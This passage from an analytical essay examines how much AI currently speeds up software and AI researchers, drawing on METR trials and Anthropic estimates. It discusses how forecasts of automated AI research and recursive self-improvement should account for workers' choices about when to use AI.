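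The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. Including unreleased models makes that harder to believe, and the newest of them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. The distinction matters because the faster pace may not continue after a single jump. If an index normally rises by 10 points a year, a one-time gain of 9 points produces one year at 1.9x, and then progress returns to 10 points a year.

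METR offers two explanations for why the figure drops to 1.4x when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks, where progress may be faster than in messier work. In an earlier study listed in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed a benchmark's automated tests.

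### Separating AI from computing power

Faster progress at Anthropic could come from growth in training compute, the computing power used to train its models. Steady growth in compute was already part of the old pace. Suppose, as an invented example, that it provided half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025 and everything else provided the other half, so each contributed 0.5 to an old pace of 1. If compute kept growing at the same rate, it still contributes 0.5 to the new pace of 1.9, so everything else must have risen from 0.5 to 1.4, or 2.8x. If compute's contribution doubled to 1, everything else rose only from 0.5 to 0.9, or 1.8x.

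METR had access to Anthropic's actual figures. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but much less sure how much of the rest is due to AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI is the cause.

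If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1x to 1.9x, AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.72x. The speedup over no AI also includes the help that staff had before October 2025. If AI was already raising the pace by 10% then, the total speedup is 1.1 × 1.72, or about 1.9x. Both figures are compatible with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. They are also below the researcher uplift of more than 2x that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output, as we would expect if computing power limits how much faster researchers can advance AI.

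Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. Mowshowitz says the missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to disclose which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, so readers at least know where the gaps are. The full data might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

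Still, METR doesn't seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. The finding also affected METR's view of Anthropic's safeguards. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

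Public records could provide a similar comparison without redactions. METR researchers have looked at the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and at who or what made the improvements in NanoGPT speedruns, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can check such data, but they provide little evidence about productivity inside a particular company.

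### Persuading people to work without AI

A trial can directly measure today's workers' uplift over working without AI only if some of them work without it. In its account of the second trial, METR listed several ways to make such a trial more feasible.

One way to get workers to do tasks without AI is to pay them more. This gets more expensive as AI improves, because tasks done without AI take longer relative to those done with it. Suppose a trial has 400 AI-disallowed tasks that would each take two hours with AI. If uplift is 1.2x, the tasks take 960 hours without AI and cost $144,000 at $150 an hour. If uplift is 5x, they take 4,000 hours and cost $600,000.

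Researchers could save money by raising pay only for AI-disallowed tasks, but a higher hourly rate would reward developers for working slowly on those tasks, which would make AI look more useful than it is. A flat bonus for each finished task avoids this problem but has the drawbacks that led METR to reject bonuses in its first trial.

METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments. A developer who won't do half her work without AI for months might agree to do so for a week. Researchers could also ask her to submit everything she does that week, which would leave her less room to hold tasks back. She could still wait until the week was over to do jobs that AI would do quickly. If those jobs would normally take a third of her week, the trial would miss that third of her work, which probably has the largest uplift. A week is also too short to learn a new tool or finish a large project.

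Assigning everyone a fixed task and giving only half of them AI prevents this kind of postponement. METR mentions this as a simpler design it could return to. The design would measure uplift over no AI, which the Fable 5 pilot couldn't do, but only on the chosen task and only for people willing to risk having to do it without AI.

Another option is to randomize by developer instead of by task. Each person uses AI for all their tasks or for none, so they have no reason to save certain tasks for the AI condition. Developers with AI could also run several agents at once and choose different work, as they normally do, and researchers could compare the value of the two groups' output. However, METR expects this design to worsen selection bias in who joins, since every participant risks losing AI completely.

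It also needs many more people. In the second trial, 57 developers completed about 800 tasks, or 14 each. Suppose the logarithm of task time has a standard deviation of 1 among one developer's tasks, and that developers' averages differ with a standard deviation of 0.5. These values are invented, but they show the size of the problem:

| What researchers randomize | Standard error of the effect | Range around an uplift of 1.2x |
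|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2 × 1 ÷ √800 = 0.07 | 1.04x to 1.38x |
| Developers | 2 × √(0.5² + 1²/14) ÷ √57 = 0.15 | 0.89x to 1.61x |

Randomizing tasks compares each developer with herself, so differences between developers cancel out. When researchers randomize developers instead, a group that happens to include several fast people looks as if its condition helped. With these numbers, a trial that randomized developers would need about 260 of them, roughly 4.5 times as many, to be equally precise. Researchers could reduce that number by recording how fast each developer worked beforehand, but most developers' recent work already involves AI.

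### Taking AI away for a month

METR's survey asked people to imagine losing AI for a month. METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents in future surveys, which would give respondents a reason to answer carefully.

Economists have a standard way to do this. Each worker names the lowest payment for which she would give up AI for a month. The researchers then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she receives that amount and loses access. Otherwise, she keeps AI and receives nothing. Her price affects whether she loses AI but not how much she receives for it, so she does best by naming her true price. If she asks for $5,000 when $3,000 would be enough, she would miss out on a $4,000 offer she would gladly have accepted.

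This could also produce a comparison group, because chance alone decides who loses access among workers who named the same price. If ten people each ask for $3,000, and offers are equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $6,000, about five will go without AI. The difference in output between the two groups gives uplift for people with that price. Comparing everyone who loses AI with everyone who keeps it would repeat the selection problem, since those who lose it mostly named low prices. Repeating the same-price comparison at other prices would show whether those who value AI most also gain most from it. Anyone whose price is above the highest offer always keeps AI, so the most committed users would still be missing.

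The price a worker would accept to give up AI may not reflect its value to her company. METR therefore proposes asking employers what they would need in return for their staff losing access. It also suggests asking workers what they would accept to give up other useful tools, to see whether their answers about AI are unusual.

Even a real withdrawal has two limits. Like the developer in a one-week trial, a worker may put off the tasks AI does best until she gets it back, which would hide part of the loss. The month would also measure how much productivity falls when she loses AI, which can be more than it rose when she first got it. Someone who has delegated most of her coding for a year may be out of practice, and may be responsible for a lot of AI-written code she has never read.

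## How forecasts of automated AI research should treat voluntary use

Forecasting when AI will automate AI research requires estimating how much AI helps researchers now, or its "uplift". Uplift depends on when researchers choose to use AI, but the two forecasting models that rely on uplift most directly leave this choice out. Both assume that uplift is above 1x, so one can't extrapolate a lower value and the other can't produce one.

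### Extrapolating uplift minus one

The AI Futures Project originally based its forecasts on time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the automation of AI research into three stages. AI first takes over coding, then research taste (the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers. The model estimated when the coding stage would end by extrapolating time horizon, so workers' decisions about when to use AI didn't affect the forecast.

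In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives to time horizon and gave uplift the most weight. They define the end of the coding stage as the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

This milestone is itself a test of whether a company would opt out of AI. A worker who declines AI for a task compares her speed with and without it, whereas the company compares using AI without engineers to using engineers without AI, and makes one choice for all its coding.

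In the simplest version of the forecast, the remainder after subtracting one from uplift doubles at a steady pace, so

months to milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift at milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at the milestone. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the milestone would arrive in May 2028.

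The formula works only if the starting value is above 1x, because it doubles the difference between that value and 1. At exactly 1x, the difference is zero and stays zero. The 0.84x from METR's first trial gives a difference of −0.16, which doubling would make more negative.

The full AI Futures Model uses the same two estimates, today's uplift and its doubling time, to set up the part that combines human and AI coding. It then calculates when the milestone arrives, allowing for changes in computing power and AI's effect on research. Its median uplift at the milestone is 32x. Kokotajlo prefers 20x because the full model doesn't account for using AI on coding tasks that people do more efficiently. The difference hardly matters, since going from 20x to 32x takes only three and a half months at his doubling time.

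The three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project took as a somewhat encouraging sign. But the same people guessed the inputs for all three, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing its inputs.

### Uplift from the automated share of work

Thomas Kwa's simpler timelines model, which METR published in February 2026, has 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. It calculates uplift from f, the share of AI research and development that AI has automated:

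uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Suppose a project would take ten hours by hand, and AI can do four hours of that work in negligible time. People do the other six hours of work, so the project takes six hours and the uplift is 1.67x. This is Amdahl's law. Kwa assumes that f, the share of the work AI does, was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33x to 2x.

Uplift can't fall below 1x in this model because f, the share of work AI does, can't be negative. To get 0.84x, AI would have to do −19% of the work. The model counts a task as automated only if AI does it much faster than people, so it implicitly assumes that nobody uses AI on a task where it slows them down.

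The AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, and Kwa's model implies the same if effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows at a constant rate. In Kwa's formula, uplift minus one equals f ÷ (1 − f), the ratio of automated to remaining work. Kwa assumes that f follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises, so this ratio doubles at regular intervals under that constant growth.

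Kwa starts with efficiency growing 5x a year and computing power 2.6x, so effective compute grows 13x a year. At the automation speeds Kwa considers plausible, uplift minus one would double every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range, although his figure covers only coding, which AI may be automating sooner than the rest of research.

In Kwa's formula, an uplift of 20x means that AI has automated 95% of the work. A company at that point would still need engineers to do the other 5%. A reader of the August update raised this problem, arguing that evidence of AI working independently should count for much more than evidence that it speeds people up. The AI Futures Model avoids this problem by letting its automation curve continue past 100%, so AI can eventually do every coding task. Kwa conservatively assumes that automation never quite reaches 100% and forecasts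 when it will pass 99%, with a median date in 2032. A forecast based on 20x is therefore too early if the last few percent of tasks are much harder to automate than the rest.

### Serial and parallel uplift

Kwa's formula gives parallel uplift. When AI takes over half the tasks, the people who used to do them can move to the remaining tasks, which then have twice as many people. With 2x serial uplift, each person would instead work twice as fast at everything. Redwood Research considers parallel uplift much less useful than serial uplift of the same size. Doubling the number of researchers rarely halves the time a project takes, because people have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others.

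The AI Futures Model converts parallel uplift into serial uplift by taking a square root, so a parallel uplift of 4x corresponds to a serial uplift of 2x. This matters when using a trial to set f, as Kwa suggests, because a trial that times one person on one task at a time measures something closer to serial uplift. If the measured uplift is 1.2x, putting that number directly into Kwa's formula gives an f of 17%. Squaring it first to convert it to parallel uplift gives 1.44x and an f of 31%.

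### Why a start near one makes the forecast fragile

METR's second trial gave estimates of 1.04x and 1.2x, which are plausible starting values for a forecast. The table shows how many months it would take to reach 20x from each estimate and from Kokotajlo's 2x.

| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 66 |
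| 1.04x | 31 | 44 | 89 |

With a doubling time of five months, starting from 1.04x instead of 2x delays the milestone by almost two years. The trial's margins of error matter even more. For the new recruits, the range runs from 0.92x, which gives no date for the milestone, to 1.18x, which puts it 34 months away.

A bias in the starting value can also distort the doubling time, so a trial that underestimates uplift can make the forecast too early. Suppose true uplift rises from 1.10x to 1.20x in six months, so uplift minus one doubles once. At that rate, uplift reaches 20x after another 39 months. Now suppose selection lowers both measurements by 0.06, to 1.04x and 1.14x. Uplift minus one then seems to have grown from 0.04 to 0.14, which implies a doubling time of 3.3 months and puts 20x only 23 or 24 months away.

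The forecaster could also make the opposite error and see no growth at all if developers withhold more tasks as the tools improve.

Surveys have the same weakness. The AI Futures Project derives one doubling time from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend in capabilities.

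They argue that exaggeration by staff would have little effect on the doubling time unless it had grown over time. But with a starting value so close to one, even constant exaggeration matters. If both answers were 1.2 times too high, the true figures would be 1.04x and 3.33x, and the doubling time before any adjustment for Mythos would fall from two months to 1.2 months. If the 1.25x was right but the 4x should have been 2x, the unadjusted doubling time would rise to 3.5 months. The first survey also covered only heavy users of Claude Code. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who think the doubling time is longer.

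He sensibly treats the 1.04x from METR's trial as roughly a lower bound because of the selection effects, and bases his 2x on several other sources, including a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI speeds up research labor at AI companies by 1.7x. The developers in the trial worked on open-source projects, though, so it doesn't strictly give a lower bound for staff at AI companies.

### A treatment for modelers

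The evidence on workers' choices instead suggests extrapolating potential uplift and calculating realized uplift from it. The approach below is an inference from that evidence, not an established method.

A modeler would start with a spread of potential uplifts across tasks, weighted by the hours each takes by hand. As before, let the logarithm of potential uplift have mean m and standard deviation d. Workers then decide based on what they believe. Let b be the factor by which they typically overestimate AI, and e the standard deviation of their random errors, also in logarithms. Finally, let a be the share of work for which they consider using AI at all. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the share of by-hand time they can expect to spend is

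1 − a × [F(k) − exp(−m + d²/2) × F(k − d²/D)]

where D = √(d² + e²), k = (m + ln b)/D, and F is again the standard normal distribution function. Realized uplift is 1 divided by this share. F(k) is the proportion of tasks on which workers use AI, among those where they consider it, and the other term in the square brackets is the time those tasks take with AI. With correct beliefs and full adoption, this reduces to the earlier formula for free choice.

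The table shows realized uplift with d = 0.7 and full adoption, for two values of median potential uplift.

| Workers' beliefs about AI | Median potential uplift 0.84x | Median potential uplift 1x |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.16x | 1.24x |
| Too high by a factor of 1.6 on every task | 1.07x | 1.14x |
| Too high by a factor of 1.6, plus random errors (e = 0.7) | 0.98x | 1.06x |

Forecasts should apply the 1x floor to individual tasks. A task done by hand counts as 1x, while a task done with AI counts at its potential uplift, even if that is below 1x. Total uplift can therefore fall below 1x, as in the bottom row. Setting a minimum of 1x on total uplift would rule out in advance the slowdown found in METR's first trial.

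Adoption takes time, so *a* should rise gradually, and beliefs about the tools should lag behind what they can do. In an invented example, a developer has five tasks that each take an hour by hand, and each new version of an AI tool does all of them twice as fast as the previous version. With the first version, their potential uplifts are 0.06x, 0.13x, 0.25x, 0.5x and 1x. She judges each new version by the previous one, so she uses AI on a task only if the previous version would have sped it up. The last column shows what a trial would measure if she withheld the task that AI helps with most.

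| Version | Highest potential uplift | Forced-use uplift | Realized uplift, correct beliefs | Realized uplift, beliefs one version behind | Uplift in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1x | 0.16x | 1.00x | 1.00x | 1.00x |
| 2 | 2x | 0.32x | 1.11x | 1.00x | 1.00x |
| 3 | 4x | 0.65x | 1.33x | 1.18x | 1.00x |
| 4 | 8x | 1.29x | 1.74x | 1.48x | 1.23x |
| 5 | 16x | 2.58x | 2.58x | 2.05x | 1.68x |
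| 6 | 32x | 5.16x | 5.16x | 3.40x | 2.78x |

Potential uplift doubles with every version, but the worker's realized uplift stays at 1x for two versions and then climbs. The trial shows no uplift for the first three versions. A forecaster who relied on it could not estimate a doubling time until version 5, when there are first two consecutive results above 1x. A forecaster who timed AI on all five tasks, including those the worker declines to use it for, could see the steady doubling by version 2.

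Extrapolating the value of uplift minus one works reasonably well for later versions of the tool. The worker's realized uplift reaches 20x with version 8, and an extrapolation from versions 4 and 5 would place that point between versions 8 and 9. The method is least reliable when uplift is still close to one, as it was in METR's trials.

The remaining step is to infer uplift from trial results, which don't measure it directly. For each plausible combination of potential uplifts, beliefs and adoption, the modeler can simulate what the trial would have recorded after developers declined AI on some tasks and withheld others from the trial. The modeler then gives more weight to combinations whose simulated results are close to the real ones. In this analysis, tasks that developers did by hand are censored data, and withheld tasks are truncated data. If researchers asked developers to list the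 tasks they withheld, those tasks would also be censored rather than truncated, which would make them easier to model.

The forecast can depend heavily on how much work developers withheld. Suppose AI would have given METR's new recruits a 5x speedup on the tasks they withheld, and that the gain above 1x doubles every five months. Starting from the uncorrected 1.04x, reaching 20x would take 44 months. It would take 36 months if the withheld tasks made up 10% of the recruits' hours, 29 months if they made up 30%, and 24 months if they made up 50%.

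Many of these inputs would still be guesses. Nobody has measured d for AI researchers, and a model with more parameters can fit a few noisy trials in many ways. But unlike a single starting value, these inputs could be measured separately, for example by randomizing AI use on a fixed set of tasks and recording forecasts beforehand.

### From researcher uplift to research speedup

A forecast of AI progress also has to account for computing power. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's 4x survey figure, suggests that the pace of algorithmic research depends on labor and computing power roughly as

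research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

Researcher uplift here is serial. If it doubles and computing power doesn't change, research goes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Doubling research speed requires a researcher uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x. Kwa applies the same exponents to the 2.83x estimate from Anthropic's code output and gets a research speedup of 1.77x.

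Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't provide. For overall AI progress to double, algorithmic research would have to go 2.5 times as fast, which requires a researcher uplift of 5.3x.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible. The table shows the same calculation for that range.

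| Exponent on labor | Uplift needed to double algorithmic research | Uplift needed to double overall AI progress | Overall speedup from 2.83x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 3.7x | 1.71x |
| 0.55 | 3.5x | 5.3x | 1.51x |
| 0.3 | 10x | 21x | 1.24x |

The exponent therefore matters more than most disagreements about uplift itself. Other estimates of the uplift needed to double overall progress also vary widely. Greenblatt thinks the AI Futures Model implies about 8x. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which would be about 40x if Anthropic meant the survey's 4x literally. Greenblatt is very skeptical of that figure.

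Historical data don't settle how easily labor can replace computing power in AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated this using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The two were substitutes in one version of their model but complements in another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI models. If they are strong complements, faster researchers would soon be waiting for computers, and the formula above would overstate the gain from high uplift.

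The type of labor that AI speeds up also matters. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because research also needs other kinds of labor. A forecaster who used the 1.6x figure as the research speedup would count a 60% gain instead of 15 to 20%, overstating AI's contribution at least threefold.

The conversion from researcher uplift to overall progress can also be run in reverse as a rough check on the estimates. METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. With Greenblatt's constants, that requires a researcher uplift of 3.7x. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The gap isn't large given how uncertain METR was about the overall change in pace. Staff may also have become faster between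 Kwa's estimate in July and METR's in October.

METR's result has already changed forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, the earliest forecast in the group was Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone before 2029. The change came from evidence about the pace of a whole company, which already reflects its staff's choices about whether to use AI.

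### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Uplift also matters for whether AI progress will keep accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI's help with research would be enough for progress to accelerate even if computing power and the number of researchers stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their condition requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. They set this to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have been roughly tripling each year. The second is how much capabilities rise when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The third is how much research effort increases with each point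 on the index. Given the first two values, each point has to add more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual growth in uplift per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that developers used in METR's first trial. They assume that uplift was about 1x when 3.7 Sonnet came out, and they take the later value of 4x from Anthropic's survey. Fourfold growth over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though they think 4x is very likely too high.

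This calculation is much less sensitive to a starting uplift near 1x, because it uses growth in uplift itself, without subtracting one. Starting from 0.84x instead of 1x only raises the estimated growth rate from 9% to 10% per point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent acceleration. If realized uplift had stayed at 1x for the first eight points, as it did early in the five-task example, all the growth would have come in the last eight, at 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

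However, research effort depends on computing power as well as uplift. With Greenblatt's exponent, an uplift of 4x raises research effort only 2.1x, or about 10% per point over eight points. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the gain per point is probably rising and that uplift tends to overstate it, so their estimate is weak evidence about the newest models. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as "very loose" and says that a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

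A trial comparing two AI models could measure more directly how much extra capability raises productivity. Cunningham and colleagues ask for an experiment on this question, and METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 has the right basic design. Researchers would need to repeat it on a wider range of research tasks and relate the speedup to the difference between the models' scores.

### Whose choices the forecast should model

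Average uplift may be the wrong number to use if a few people do most of the important research. Suppose one researcher in ten produces half of a company's progress and gets an uplift of 4x, while the other nine get 1.1x. The plain average is 1.39x, but the average weighted by output is 2.55x. The plain average can also be too high. If the most productive researcher gets 1.1x and the others get 4x, the plain average is 3.71x, while the weighted average is again 2.55x.

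Modelers should therefore weight people and tasks by their contribution to research where they can. There is little evidence about which case is more realistic. The least experienced developers at Microsoft and the lowest-rated customer service staff at Alibaba seemed to gain the most from AI, which suggests the second case, but neither group was doing AI research.

AI companies also differ from the open-source projects in METR's trials. Their staff can use models before release and probably know more about what AI does well. Many may also work on shared code that they don't know in detail, where AI can help more than it helped developers with five years' experience of a project. These differences suggest higher uplift. But enthusiasm for the company's own product could lead staff to overuse it, and AI companies also differ from one another. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that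 Google DeepMind's own models speed up its staff much less than its competitors' models do, although Google DeepMind's staff might be using Anthropic's models. Open-source trials may be more useful for learning how potential uplift varies and how people misjudge it than for estimating current uplift at a particular company.

The most serious objection is that workers may soon stop choosing when to use AI. Anthropic describes how its staff went from copying chatbots' output into text editors to using agents that write entire files. Once agents run unattended, developers no longer decide task by task whether AI will help. Instead, the company decides how many agents to run and which projects to give them. These decisions are much coarser, so the company loses some of the benefit of not using AI for tasks it does badly.

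AI use can also slow a company's research in a way its staff may not notice, because agents use computing power that could otherwise go to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents take 20% of the computing power for experiments, Greenblatt's formula implies that the pace of research falls by about 10%, and researcher uplift has to reach 1.2x to make up for it. With an uplift of only 1.1x, the company's research is about 5% slower even though every researcher is faster with AI.

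A company that notices this can cut back on agents, so the floor at one could still hold for research as a whole. But the company would have to know how fast its research would go without AI, which is even harder to judge than the time for a single task. It may also be reluctant to cut back while competitors are expanding. Forecasts should therefore include the company's decision as well as the workers'. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI being able to do research and companies letting it, and leave the decision to automate for future work. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

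The option to decline AI may not last. The Automated Coder test is whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI. A company that would rather lose its engineers, and then fires them, cannot go back to working by hand if the AI turns out to be worse than expected.
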